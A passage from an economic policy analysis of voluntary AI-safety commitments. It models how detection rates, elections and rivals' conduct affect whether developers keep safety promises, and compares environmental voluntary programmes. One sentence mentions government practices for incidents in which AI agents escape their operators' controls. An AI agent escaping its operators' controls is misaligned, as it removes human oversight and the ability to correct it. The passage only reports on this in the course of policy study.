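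The other difference is that Dawson and Segerson assume joining has little effect on competition. A factory may lose few customers to one with dirtier chimneys, but an AI developer that waits three weeks could lose many customers to one that doesn't. The developer that waits then does the free-rider's share of the work and also gives the free-rider G.

### Promises that depend on rivals

A developer can avoid being the only one that waits by making its promise conditional on its rivals. In the lower part of Han and colleagues' middle range, the most common strategy is to work safely only with a partner that has made the same promise. Anthropic and OpenAI both have clauses about rivals in their safety policies.

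Anthropic now promises less in its safety policy than it used to. The old policy, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before its models reached the next capability level. Since version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, Anthropic has separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July, the company says it can't commit to following those recommendations unilaterally.

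OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has included a clause about rivals since April 2025. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework. OpenAI was still using the framework on 1 September to assess GPT-6 Astra.

| Developer | Condition | What the developer promises |
|---|---|---|
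| Anthropic | It has a highly capable model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay as needed until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic | It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument | Match or exceed their overall reduction of risk, with delays if needed |
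| Anthropic | A competitor has a significantly better safety measure that Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | A significant effort to match it, but not necessarily a delay |
| OpenAI | It has rigorously confirmed that a rival has released or developed a dangerously capable model without comparable safeguards | It may lower its own safeguards, within limits |

The first two clauses cover only very advanced models. Anthropic's threshold is roughly a model that could replace all its research staff at a competitive cost, or one that helps double the pace of AI progress. Some of its other plans don't depend on what rivals do, including maintaining its current protections against its models helping people with basic scientific training make biological weapons.

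OpenAI's clause lets the company lower its safeguards only if it judges that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, publicly acknowledges the change, and keeps its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

If OpenAI can't tell what a rival has done, it has to keep its safeguards where they are, but the clauses don't require Anthropic to delay in the same situation. This uncertainty is probably common. According to Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, OpenAI said in an essay of 30 November 2026 that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other developers follow comparable standards.

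Even with good information, Anthropic's second clause is hard to trigger because it requires strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were five competitors and each had an independent 80 per cent chance of qualifying, all five would qualify only about a third of the time.

### Are these clauses realistic or empty?

Anthropic defends its clauses by arguing that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If the careful ones stopped while the others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones could no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic admits that this situation hasn't arisen yet but considers it likely enough to prepare for.

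The models in this section partly support making the promise conditional. An unconditional promise fails once c + G exceeds what the developer has to lose, so it is more honest to say in advance when the promise will lapse. A conditional promise can also encourage rivals to be careful, because a rival has less to fear from waiting if it knows that its restraint will oblige Anthropic to wait too. But this works only if the rival can show that it is being careful and Anthropic believes it.

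The opposing case is that competition is normal in this industry, so a promise that lapses under competition may never apply when it is needed. Anthropic's first clause binds the company while it has a clear lead, when G is small and it would lose little by waiting. Once a careless rival catches up, no clause requires a delay. OpenAI's clause has a similar weakness, because the least careful developer can determine how far everyone else may lower their standards. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of that clause soon after OpenAI published it.

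The requirement not to raise overall risk may also be weaker than it looks. If one dangerous model is already available, a second or third may add little to the total risk. Each developer could then truthfully say that its decision had made little difference.

Both companies have kept some freedom to be more cautious than their clauses require. In April, Anthropic clarified that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and the July text adds that it "would strongly consider" pausing even in cases the clauses don't cover. According to Free Press Journal, OpenAI said that it paused work on its most capable models in September and that this hurt its competitive position. That is some evidence against the claim that competition prevents a developer from stopping alone, although the pause was short and followed embarrassing incidents.

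The clauses are a problem for a government that ties its support to these promises, even if the companies wrote them in good faith. A developer that invokes one to skip a safety measure hasn't broken its promise, so it keeps its support. To challenge that, the regulator would have to know what the rivals had done and what the developer believed about them. The effect would be similar to that of the regulator accepting weaker tests, as it might when the prize grows, except that the developer would decide how much weaker.

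A government could reduce this problem by judging the conditions itself. If it had access to all the leading developers, it could tell each of them whether the others were keeping comparable safeguards, without revealing trade secrets. It could also make its support depend on developers accepting its judgement. A developer could then wait with some confidence that its rivals were waiting too, and couldn't use mere suspicion of them as an excuse not to wait.

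## What happens when the government changes?

A developer that holds back because officials have promised to watch its rivals is relying on people who may leave office before its next release. The basic model represents this risk as h, the chance per release that the government stops honouring the bargain. With b = 15, c = 10 and δ = 0.95, the bargain can survive this risk.

| Share of breaches the regulator detects and acts on (q) | Highest tolerable chance of collapse per release (h) |
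|---|---|
| All | 30% |
| Half | 16% |
| A fifth | 4% |

Political stability matters most for governments that are poor at detecting breaches. A regulator that catches every breach can keep a developer to its commitments even if the bargain has a 50% chance of lasting two more releases. If the regulator catches a fifth of breaches, the bargain needs a 50% chance of lasting about 16 releases, or three years at OpenAI's pace.

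### An election has a date

Suppose a developer releases a model every six weeks, somewhat faster than OpenAI did in 2025, and the bargain has a 50 per cent chance of collapsing during each four-year presidential term. Spread evenly over the term's 35 releases, that risk is about 2 per cent per release, which is within every limit in the table. But if the risk comes from a new president, nearly all of it falls at one moment.

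At the last release before a handover, a breach still saves the developer 10. If the successor honours the bargain, and we ignore later elections, the bargain is worth 5/0.05 = 100 to the developer from the next release on, or 95 today. The developer therefore keeps its promise only if 95, multiplied by q and by the chance that the successor honours the bargain, is at least 10. The last column of the next table allows for the same risk at every later election.

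| Share of breaches detected and acted on | Lowest chance that the successor honours the bargain | The same, counting later elections |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Half | 0.21 | 0.24 |
| A fifth | 0.53 | 0.57 |

So if the regulator catches a fifth of breaches, a 50 per cent chance of survival isn't enough. The developer expects to lose 9.5 and save 10 by breaching at the last release, so it cheats. If the regulator foresees this and refuses to support that release, the developer has less to lose at the release before, where it now expects to lose only 9.0 from a breach. It cheats there too, and the bargain unravels release by release back to the start of the term. Nobody could predict this from the average risk of 2 per cent alone. The regulator could prevent the unravelling by supporting the last release anyway and accepting that the developer will probably cheat on it. In this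 example, the prospect of that support is just enough to keep the developer honest until then.

American elections also leave a gap before power changes hands. The next president will be elected on 7 November 2028 and take office on 20 January 2029, more than ten weeks later. Developers will make one or two releases in that time, knowing who has won. If the winner has promised to scrap the bargain, the outgoing officials will have almost nothing left to threaten them with.

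### Trust in a government that can change its mind

A government that breaks its word also makes it harder for its successors to win trust. In *Public trust and government betrayal*, Phelan (2006) modelled households that decide in each period whether to produce goods. An honest government always taxes them at a fixed rate, while an opportunistic one can seize everything they produce. Households can't tell which kind is in power, and they don't notice when one occasionally replaces the other.

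In earlier reputation models, where the government's type never changes, an opportunistic government imitates an honest one forever, because seizing households' goods even once would expose it permanently. In Phelan's model, trust can recover after a seizure, because households know that an honest government may have taken over since. If households expected an opportunistic government to seize their goods every time, it would want to hold back once, because that small sacrifice would let it pass for honest. If they expected it never to seize their goods, they would go on trusting it even after a seizure, so it would lose nothing by seizing them. It therefore seizes goods at random until households fully trust it again, and then it does so for certain.

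Trust returns slowly in the running example. Suppose developers must take safety measures costing 10 before they find out whether the government will give them support worth 15. They will take the measures only if they are at least two-thirds sure of getting the support. Suppose also that the government has a 5 per cent chance of changing type at each release. Just after a betrayal, developers put the chance that the government is honest at only 5 per cent. Each time the government then honours the bargain, their estimate rises, to 12, 21, 33 and 50 per cent. After the fifth time it reaches 72 per cent and all developers take part again. At OpenAI's pace of releases, that takes almost a year. If the chance of a change is only 1 per cent per release, recovery takes nine releases, because developers find it harder to believe that the government has changed.

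During the recovery, developers face a one-in-three chance of another betrayal at each release, which later falls to 5 per cent. Phelan's model thus reproduces a pattern he saw in real governments, in which those that have recently broken their word are the most likely to do so again.

The model has so many households that none can affect what the government does, but a company that supplies the Pentagon might. Phelan also notes that other equilibria exist if players can react to the past in more complicated ways. Because changes of government are hidden in the model and elections are public, the model better describes a president who stays in office but starts listening to different advisers, leaving developers unsure whether last year's promise still holds.

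### Why a party might keep its opponents' promises

An incoming party may honour its opponents' bargains because it wants them to honour its own. *The dynamics of political compromise* (Dixit, Grossman and Gul, 2000) models two parties whose political strength varies over time. In each period, the party in power divides a fixed prize. The working-paper version, *A Theory of Political Compromise*, describes the result as tacit cooperation, in which a party that could take everything leaves some for its opponents and expects the same when it loses power.

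Suppose the prize is 100, each party values its share at the square root of its size, and every election is a toss-up. An even split gives each party about 7.1 per term. A party that takes everything gets 10 this term, but if the winner of each later election does the same, it can expect an average of 5 per term after that. It therefore prefers an even split if it gives each term at least 0.59 times the weight of the one before. If whichever party is in power has a 90 per cent chance of winning the next election, the required weight rises to 0.88, because the party in power has less reason to fear being in opposition.

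Political turnover therefore makes a developer less confident that the current government will still be in office to reward it, but gives the parties more reason to leave each other's bargains alone. Cunha and Ornelas, in *Political Competition and the Limits of Political Compromise*, similarly find that stronger competition between parties that alternate in office can help them restrain spending. The result is less favourable if governments can issue debt, which their successors must repay. An AI policy can constrain a successor in a comparable way if the government approves data centres that are hard to close.

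Rules that protect the losing side don't necessarily help. Dixit and his co-authors found that constitutional supermajority requirements can lead to less compromise. Suppose the rules in the example guarantee the losing party 30. A return to winner-takes-all politics is then a milder punishment, so each party must give the next term at least 0.90 times the weight of this one to prefer an even split.

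### What doubtful promises cost electricity customers

There are no estimates of how much political uncertainty reduces AI developers' safety efforts, but there are estimates of how much it reduces American electricity companies' investment. *Dynamic Natural Monopoly Regulation* (Lim and Yurukoglu, 2018) estimates how much less these companies invest in local power networks because they fear later price cuts.

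The economists used data from 1990 to 2011 on utilities and the state commissions that set their prices. A commission typically has five members who serve about four years each, so its politics change often. In Michigan, the Republican share of commissioners fell steeply after voters elected a Democratic governor in 2002 and rose again after they elected a Republican in 2010. Commissions with more Republicans allowed utilities higher returns, and utilities invested more when they expected higher returns, according to the economists' summary in Microeconomic Insights, *Infrastructure investment and regulation*.

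Lim and Yurukoglu then used their model to simulate regulators who could commit fully to future returns. The value of utilities' capital rose by about 60 per cent and power cuts fell by 18 per cent. With the most conservative regulators and no formal commitment, the improvement was roughly half as large. These are simulated figures, since no state has ever had perfectly committed regulators, but they suggest that companies hold back a lot of worthwhile investment when they don't trust the next official.

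AI developers could respond in the same way. They might choose safety measures they can drop quickly, such as an extra week of tests, over expensive ones that are worthwhile only if the bargain lasts, such as rebuilding their computer systems to prevent theft.

Friendly regulators may monitor less closely. Utilities under more Republican commissions lost more electricity in transmission, which Lim and Yurukoglu attribute to laxer monitoring. Similarly, a government that likes AI developers may have a low h but also a low q. If it caught only a tenth of breaches, the threat would fail in the running example even if that government were certain to stay in power forever, because the developer would save 10 by breaching and lose an expected 9.5.

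### What Washington has reversed since 2025

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety test results to the government. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. His administration said Biden's approach "hinders AI innovation", according to The National's *Will Democrats stop Trump's 'flourishing' AI and data centre policies?* (2026).

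The US AI Safety Institute, which had signed the testing agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024, lasted longer. In May 2025, Axios' *AI Safety Institute to be renamed Center for AI Safety and Leadership* (2025) reported that a draft announcement gave it largely the same duties under a new name. In June, the Commerce Department instead named it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), dropping "safety" from the title. Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported that the centre would focus more on the potential of commercial AI but would still evaluate safety and vulnerabilities.

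Observers disagreed about how much had changed. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, welcomed the continuation of the institute's core mission, which he thought reflected bipartisan support. Carvao (2025) saw a turn away from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie was right about testing, since the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that the centre had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, a process that began under Biden.

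The administration went further in June 2026 with Executive Order 14409, the voluntary scheme for reviewing models before release. According to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*, Trump had pulled an earlier version a few weeks before, when technology leaders were already at the White House for the signing. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* attributes the delay to worries about American competitiveness. Trump, who had begun by revoking his predecessor's order, was now asking developers for early access to their models.

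By October 2026 the testing centre had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that Trump had ordered agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The centre was still working, and had helped write ten voluntary practices for handling incidents in which AI agents escape their operators' controls. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* describes a chemistry test that came out of a partnership agreed in February 2025.

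The centre's independence and resources look weaker, which gives Carvao's reading some support. It hired a director in April and dismissed that person within days, and the next one resigned after a few months, according to *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an Associated Press report published by América TeVé. The report also says that officials at the centre were recently asked to report informally to a White House office. The centre gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped publishing its findings on some AI systems. A developer's agreement with the centre can therefore stay the same while the odds that the centre will notice a breach change considerably.

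Elections explain only some of these changes. Anthropic lost government support twice in the middle of a presidential term without breaking a safety promise. The Pentagon banned its products in March 2026, and the Commerce Department restricted two of its models in June. At OpenAI's pace, a developer would have made about ten releases since Trump returned to office. Two losses in ten releases suggest an h of about 0.2, which is too high for the bargain to hold if the regulator catches only half of breaches. However, two events affecting one company are far too few for a reliable estimate.

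### A Democratic Congress under a Republican president

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Franzen, 2026, *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means*). By the next day they had at least 54 of the 100 Senate seats and a gain of at least 30 seats in the House (The Tribune, *Democrats flex congressional majorities as Trump accepts electoral losses*). The new Congress meets in January 2027, but Trump remains president until January 2029. He told reporters after the vote that he has "the power of the veto."

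| Threat to a developer | Who controls it from January 2027 | Effect of the election |
|---|---|---|
| A new federal law | Congress, subject to the president's veto | Somewhat stronger |
| Hearings and subpoenas | Democratic committee chairs | Much stronger |
| Lost contracts, export restrictions or exclusion from the review scheme | The president and his agencies | Unchanged |
| State AI laws | State legislatures and attorneys general | More secure, because Congress is less likely to override them |
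| Limits on data centres | Mostly states and local authorities | Stronger in some places |

The chance of a new law depends largely on Trump. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, expects Congress to pass a strong law in the first few months of 2027, requiring testing and government approval of the most powerful models. He thinks Trump might sign it, because an election defeat could lead Trump to change his advisers and AI companies will soften their opposition as they prepare for a possible Democratic president. Law firms are more cautious. National Law Review expects momentum behind safety bills but also a real possibility of gridlock.

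With 56 Senate seats, the most that Hashim thought possible, Democrats would still need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. To override a veto, they would need 11 Republicans in the Senate and dozens in the House. Suppose a law would cost a developer 30 units per release, Congress had a 20 per cent chance of passing it before the election, and Trump had a 10 per cent chance of signing it. Under the logic of the legislative-threat models, the developer would accept a commitment costing up to 0.6 units per release to avoid a 2 per cent chance of the law. If the election raised the chance of passage in Congress to 60 per cent, the developer would accept up to 1.8 units. If the chance of Trump signing also rose to 50 per cent, it would accept up to 9.

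A law that had to wait for the next president would be a weak threat for now, because January 2029 is about 11 releases away at OpenAI's pace. For passing a law sooner, 2027 is more promising than 2028, which is an election year. In Ortner's *Legislative Bargaining with Changing Political Power*, long gridlock arises only when an election is near enough, and parties always reach a compromise when it is far off.

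Hearings can begin sooner and don't need the president's signature. In *AI After The Midterms, Or What Divided Government Changes For Companies* (2026), Jones Walker expects committees to look at the review scheme for new models and says that companies that make public safety commitments could come under scrutiny. House Democratic leaders have already asked five developers to report safety incidents within 48 hours of detecting them, according to National Law Review. Developers will find such requests harder to ignore once those leaders have subpoena power.

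But a committee that exposes a breach can't cancel a Pentagon contract. If the government detects 40 per cent of breaches and acts on half of them, q, the chance that it acts on any given breach, is 0.2. Hearings that raised detection to 60 per cent would raise q to 0.3. In the running example (with β = 0.9), that is enough to make a failing threat work. If the president never acted, q would be zero however many breaches the hearings exposed. Hearings could then deter breaches only by threatening the developer's reputation or by prompting other enforcers, such as state attorneys general, to act.

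Congress can put some pressure on the president through funding and appointments. Jones Walker points out that Congress could fund or restrict the testing centre's technical staff and make tests and reports conditions of funding. The Senate can also block nominees to the Federal Trade Commission. But these powers don't give Congress control over the support that developers value most. The orders and procurement rules that Trump issued on his own authority remain in force, and he can still decide which companies get contracts and which models they may sell abroad.

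States have gained some leverage too. Gina Hinojosa, the Democrat who won the election for governor of Texas, called in her campaign for a pause on new data centres until the state adopts tougher rules, according to Mint's *US midterms 2026* (2026). She is concerned about the centres' effect on communities, so a developer couldn't avoid the pause by testing its models more carefully. The pause might even weaken a safety bargain, because the state would have fewer permits to offer.

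### A programme that ended and a deal that survived

Two older environmental bargains show what a change of government can do. In 2000, near the end of Bill Clinton's presidency, the US Environmental Protection Agency started the National Environmental Performance Track. Factories and other sites with good compliance records could join if they promised to do more for the environment than the law required. In return, the agency gave them public recognition, made them a low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some of their reporting duties. This is close to the bargain in the basic model, with lighter supervision as b.

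George W. Bush's administration kept Performance Track and expanded it to more than 500 sites. Critics doubted that all of them performed better than ordinary sites, and the agency ended the programme in 2009, within months of Barack Obama taking office. The programme had no statute of its own, so a new administrator could end it without asking Congress. Members that had kept their promises lost their benefits along with those that hadn't.

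In July 2019, as the Trump administration prepared to weaken federal emission standards, Ford, Honda, BMW and Volkswagen agreed with California to keep cutting emissions from their new cars nationwide until the 2026 model year. The agreed limits were stricter than those the Trump administration planned but looser than those set under Obama. In return, California would accept cars that met these limits as complying with its own rules, so the companies could design for a single standard.

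The administration responded in September 2019 by revoking California's permission to set its own standards, and the Justice Department began investigating whether the four companies had broken competition law. The department closed the inquiry without action a few months later. The companies stayed in the agreement, and in August 2020 they and Volvo signed binding versions of it with the state.

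Their rivals General Motors, Toyota and Fiat Chrysler instead supported the administration in court against California. General Motors changed sides in November 2020, less than three weeks after Joe Biden won the presidential election, and the other two followed early in 2021. Car makers plan models years ahead, so those that had signed with California were better placed when federal policy changed again.

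The deal lasted because California had its own legal powers and, with the states that follow its rules, a large share of the American car market. No single AI regulator outside Washington is in quite that position, but California and the European Union both have their own laws, and developers want to keep their customers in both places. The conflict could also happen again. Jones Walker notes that the Justice Department already has an Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force, though Congress could restrict funding for its cases against state AI laws. A developer that made a bargain with California might face pressure from Washington to abandon it.

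### How to protect a bargain from an election

A statute offers the most protection. In 2011 Illinois passed a law authorising its largest electricity distributor to invest $2.6 billion, bypassing the commission's usual rate-setting process. Lim and Yurukoglu found that investment by Illinois utilities then rose relative to their neighbours'. An AI law could similarly promise developers quicker permits or legal protection for as long as they kept stated commitments. A new president couldn't repeal it alone. With a 10 per cent chance of repeal at a handover, the bargain would be safe even if the regulator caught only a fifth of breaches.

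The veto makes such a law hard to pass and hard to repeal. But a hostile government can keep the law and cut its enforcement budget, which would lower q instead of raising h.

Independent agencies offer another kind of protection if their commissioners serve fixed terms that end in different years, because this spreads the risk of a change in policy over many releases. Spreading the 50 per cent risk in the earlier example evenly over a term lowers it to 2 per cent per release, which is low enough for the bargain to hold. Michigan's experience suggests that staggered terms only slow political change. An agency also needs enough members to resist pressure. The Federal Trade Commission, which is meant to have five members, had only two in August 2026, when it stopped pursuing one kind of discrimination claim.

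A developer may feel safer dealing with several governments. Suppose two regulators each offer support worth 15, and each independently has a 50 per cent chance of abandoning the bargain at the next handover. The chance that at least one continues is 75 per cent, well above the 53 per cent that the developer needs if a fifth of breaches are caught. But if each offers only half the support, one alone gives the developer 7.5, which is less than the commitment's cost of 10. Both would have to continue, and the chance of that is only 25 per cent. A second regulator therefore helps only if its support would be enough by itself. It may also make its own demands, which raise the cost, c.

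Support from both parties could make all these arrangements last longer. In July 2025, when Republicans controlled both chambers, the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a proposed moratorium on enforcing state AI laws, according to Jones Walker. The FRONTIER Act has sponsors from both parties, and in an October survey cited by National Law Review, 66 per cent of registered voters wanted more regulation of AI. The parties agree most on testing models and reporting incidents. They are less likely to agree on which companies should lose contracts or export permission for breaking a promise, and Democrats themselves disagree about licensing and liability. A testing agreement may therefore last through several presidencies, though the penalty for breaking it may change with each one.

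## How have such bargains fared in other industries?

Performance Track and the car makers' deal with California are evidence about whether a bargain can outlive the government that made it. Older industries also offer evidence on the more basic question of whether companies behave better while the bargain lasts. Governments have backed voluntary promises with tax discounts, lighter inspection and threats of legislation, and some industries have made promises with almost nothing to reward or enforce them.

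### Would the firms have improved anyway?

Companies that join a voluntary programme may differ from those that don't, a problem called *selection*. Suppose that five of ten factories have already ordered equipment that will halve their emissions. The government then invites all ten to promise a 50 per cent cut, and only those five sign, because they will meet the target anyway. Three years later, the members have halved their emissions and the others haven't changed theirs, but the programme caused none of the reduction.

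Selection can also hide a programme's benefits. If the companies with the oldest and dirtiest factories sign because they fear inspectors, they may improve more slowly than other companies but still faster than they would have without the programme.

To estimate the effect of joining a voluntary program, economists can compare members with non-members that looked similar beforehand, though this accounts only for differences recorded in the data. They can also model the decision to join and correct for hidden traits that affect both joining and later performance. The most convincing method uses a rule that determined who could join for reasons unrelated to later performance, but such rules are rare. Nobody has found one for AI, and Wang and colleagues couldn't tell how much the White House signatories would have done without signing.

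### A tax discount for British factories

In April 2001 Britain introduced the Climate Change Levy, a tax that added about 15 per cent to a typical business's energy bill. Plants in certain energy-intensive industries could reduce the tax by 80 per cent if they signed a Climate Change Agreement, which set a target for their energy use or carbon emissions. For a plant with an energy bill of £1 million, the discount was worth about £120,000 a year, a clearer value of b than most real bargains provide.

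The companies appeared to keep their side of the bargain. Martin, de Preux and Wagner (2014), in *The impact of a carbon tax on manufacturing*, report that 88 per cent of participating units complied in the first two-year period, 98 per cent in the second and 99 per cent in the third. By the end of 2002 the industries reported annual savings of 4.5 million tons of carbon, already above their 2010 target of 2.5 million.

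Martin and colleagues doubt that the targets were demanding. A slump in steel production accounted for 2.6 million tons of the savings. Each industry could choose its own baseline year, and more than two-thirds chose one before 2000, so they could count savings they had already made. The targets called for energy efficiency to improve by 11 per cent over the decade. The government expected it to improve by only 4.8 per cent without them, but other forecasts of improvement without the targets were 9.5 per cent, or 11.5 per cent including the effect of the tax.

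The government also seldom had to carry out its threat, because a plant that missed its target kept the discount if its industry as a whole had met the industry's target. About 250 units benefited from this rule in 2004. For such a plant q was zero, even though the government could measure the breach precisely.

To find out what the agreements achieved, Martin and colleagues compared plants that had signed them with plants that paid the full tax. Selection bias was a serious problem because the plants with agreements were older, larger and used more energy. To address it, the economists used an eligibility rule that allowed only plants emitting certain pollutants covered by earlier environmental rules to sign. A factory that made glass containers was eligible, for example, while one that recycled them was not, although both used a lot of energy. This let the economists separate the effect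 of the tax from the effect of which plants chose to sign.

Plants that paid the full tax cut their electricity use by 22.6 per cent relative to those with agreements. Their energy costs as a share of output fell by about 18 per cent, but a simple comparison that ignored selection showed a fall of only 2 per cent. The plants that would have responded most strongly to the full tax were the most likely to have avoided it. An evaluator who relied on the simple comparison would therefore have concluded that the agreements worked almost as well as the tax.

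The government had offered the discount to protect British companies from foreign competition, at an estimated cost of £366 million a year in lost revenue. Yet the full tax had no statistically significant effect on jobs or output, and there was no evidence that it closed plants. The study could have missed small effects. It also compared the agreements with the full tax rather than with no policy, so the agreements may still have saved some energy.

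In the basic model's terms, b was large and c was close to zero. Nearly every company complied because the commitments required so little. An AI developer that sets its own risk thresholds could also reach 99 per cent compliance by choosing thresholds that are easy to meet.

### Fewer inspections for American polluters

In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) asked companies to cut their releases of 17 toxic chemicals from 1988 levels by a third by 1992 and by half by 1995. It eventually invited 10,167 firms to join this 33/50 programme, and 1,294 did. No one could enforce the targets. Officially, members got only public recognition and some technical help. The EPA called the programme "enforcement neutral", meaning that members would be inspected and punished like any other firm.

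Innes and Sam (2008) tested that claim in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, using data on 319 manufacturing firms and their 1,257 facilities. The next table shows how often inspectors visited facilities and how often the authorities took enforcement action against them, before and after the programme began.

| Share of facilities in an average year | 1989–91 | 1992–95 |
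|---|---|---|
| Members' facilities inspected | 32.3% | 30.2% |
| Non-members' facilities inspected | 25.4% | 28.2% |
| Members' facilities facing enforcement action | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Non-members' facilities facing enforcement action | 6.1% | 10.6% |

The raw differences are modest. After controlling for factors including firm size and each facility's earlier releases and compliance record, Innes and Sam estimated that by 1995 membership had reduced inspections by 26 or 37 per cent, depending on the statistical model, and had reduced the chance of enforcement action by 44 per cent. Firms seem to have expected this treatment, since those that had faced enforcement action in 1989 or 1990 were about 12 percentage points more likely to join.

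The EPA was apparently giving members lighter treatment in practice while denying it in public. But the study measured the effect of joining, not of keeping the promise, so it doesn't show whether members that missed their targets lost that treatment. If all members got the same treatment, the reward would have encouraged firms to sign but not to follow through.

Fewer inspections are also an awkward reward because they make breaches harder to detect. In the running example, permanent withdrawal of support deters breaches only if the regulator catches at least 22 per cent of them. If it catches 30 per cent and rewards a developer with 37 per cent fewer inspections, it may catch only 19 per cent of that developer's breaches. This was less of a problem for the EPA than it would be for an AI regulator, because a separate law required factories to report their toxic releases every year.

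### Did 33/50 reduce pollution?

Between 1990 and 1996, members' releases of the 17 chemicals fell by 59 per cent and non-members' by 43 per cent. Economists have argued ever since about how much of the difference the programme caused.

*EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (Khanna and Damon, 1999), a study of the chemical industry, found a significant fall in releases from 1991 to 1993, even after correcting for selection. Membership lowered firms' immediate return on investment but raised their expected long-run profitability. Innes and Sam found a much larger reduction, equal to more than 45 per cent of members' average releases in 1990. Between 70 and 85 per cent of that reduction came in 1992, the program's first full year.

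Other researchers compared individual facilities. Bi and Khanna's *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA's Voluntary 33/50 Program* (2012) found that participating facilities reduced their releases faster than others, and that the effect looked weaker in data on whole firms. But Vidovic and Khanna's *Is Voluntary Pollution Abatement in the Absence of a Carrot or Stick* (2011) found no effect.

| Study | Comparison | Estimated effect on releases |
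|---|---|---|
| Khanna and Damon | Chemical firms that joined and firms that did not | Significant fall, 1991–93 |
| Innes and Sam | Manufacturing firms that joined and firms that did not | Fall of more than 45% |
| Bi and Khanna | Facilities that took part and facilities that did not | Faster reduction |
| Vidovic and Khanna | 2,034 facilities, all owned by 197 firms that had joined | None |

Different comparison groups explain some of this disagreement. The EPA counted a company as a member even if only one of its facilities took part. Vidovic and Khanna therefore compared facilities only within member companies, and found that those that had made their own commitments did no better than the rest. If a company's pledge led it to clean up all its facilities, though, this comparison would miss the benefit.

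The early baseline is another reason for doubt, because companies could count reductions made since 1988, three years before anyone invited them to join. Innes and Sam found some evidence that the firms that joined weren't generally those that had nearly finished making cuts. From 1988 to 1990, members in their sample cut releases by 18.5 per cent, compared with 35.5 per cent for non-members. The programme probably reduced pollution, but the estimates vary too widely to say by how much.

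### The European car makers' promise

In 1998 the European car makers' association promised that its members' new cars would emit an average of 140 grams of carbon dioxide per kilometre by 2008, a quarter less than in 1995. The European Commission accepted this promise in place of a law and said it would propose one if the industry missed the target. Japanese and Korean car makers made similar promises for 2009.

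The industry met its interim goal for 2003, largely because buyers were switching to diesel, but progress then slowed. According to European Environment Agency figures, the average for all new cars fell from about 186 grams in 1995 to about 154 in 2008, roughly 70 per cent of the promised cut.

The Commission carried out its threat by proposing a law in December 2007, before the deadline had passed, and the European Union adopted it in April 2009. The law set an average limit of 130 grams, phased in between 2012 and 2015, and gave each manufacturer its own target. Fines eventually reached €95 per car sold for every gram by which a manufacturer exceeded its target. At that rate, a company that sold a million cars and missed its target by five grams would owe €475 million.

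The average fell to about 127 grams by 2013, two years ahead of schedule. Official emissions had fallen by about 1.5 per cent a year under the promise, and fell by almost 4 per cent a year over the next five years. A recession, fuel prices and national car taxes also pushed buyers towards smaller cars, and there was no group of exempt manufacturers to compare with, so it is unclear how much of the difference the law caused. Some of the improvement also appeared only in laboratory tests. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a research group, found that cars used about 9 per cent more fuel on the road than in official tests in 2001 and about 40 per cent more by 2015.

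The threat of a law did little to make the car makers keep their promise because the penalty was so far away. A company that weighted each year at 0.8 times the year before, like the firm in Scholz's example, would in 1998 have given a fine due in 2012 only about 4 per cent of the weight of an immediate one. The target was also collective. No single company had promised to reach 140 grams, so each could leave the effort to the others, as the theory of free-riding predicts. And the law was milder than the EU's original goal of 120 grams by 2010. The car makers missed their target and still gained more than a decade without a binding limit, the kind of delay Glachant warned about.

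An American programme for metal finishers had a somewhat better result. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Griffiths, Wheeler and Wolverton, 2016), a review of earlier research, describes a study in which members did no better than other firms at first but did better in later years. The threat of regulation helped to explain the cuts made by both groups, as one would expect, since a law would bind members and non-members alike.

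### Promises with little behind them

In December 1984 a gas leak at a pesticide plant killed thousands of people in Bhopal, India. The American chemical industry's trade association responded in 1988 with Responsible Care, which required every member to adopt codes on matters such as pollution and accident prevention. The government offered nothing in return and made no specific threat. Until 2002 companies assessed their own progress, without outside certification, and faced no penalty for doing badly.

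In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, King and Lenox (2000) found that members of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation program, improved no faster than other chemical companies. Griffiths and colleagues note that members may have done worse. Differences in which companies joined could explain such a result, since those with a bad reputation had the most to gain from joining.

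Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013) dealt with that problem more directly in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, using data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They predicted whether a plant belonged to the programme from the characteristics of its owner's other plants. They assumed that those characteristics influence whether the company joins but have no direct effect on pollution at the plant in question. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by about 16 per cent. The estimate depends on that assumption, which would fail if, for example, trouble at one plant led managers to spend less on cleaning up another.

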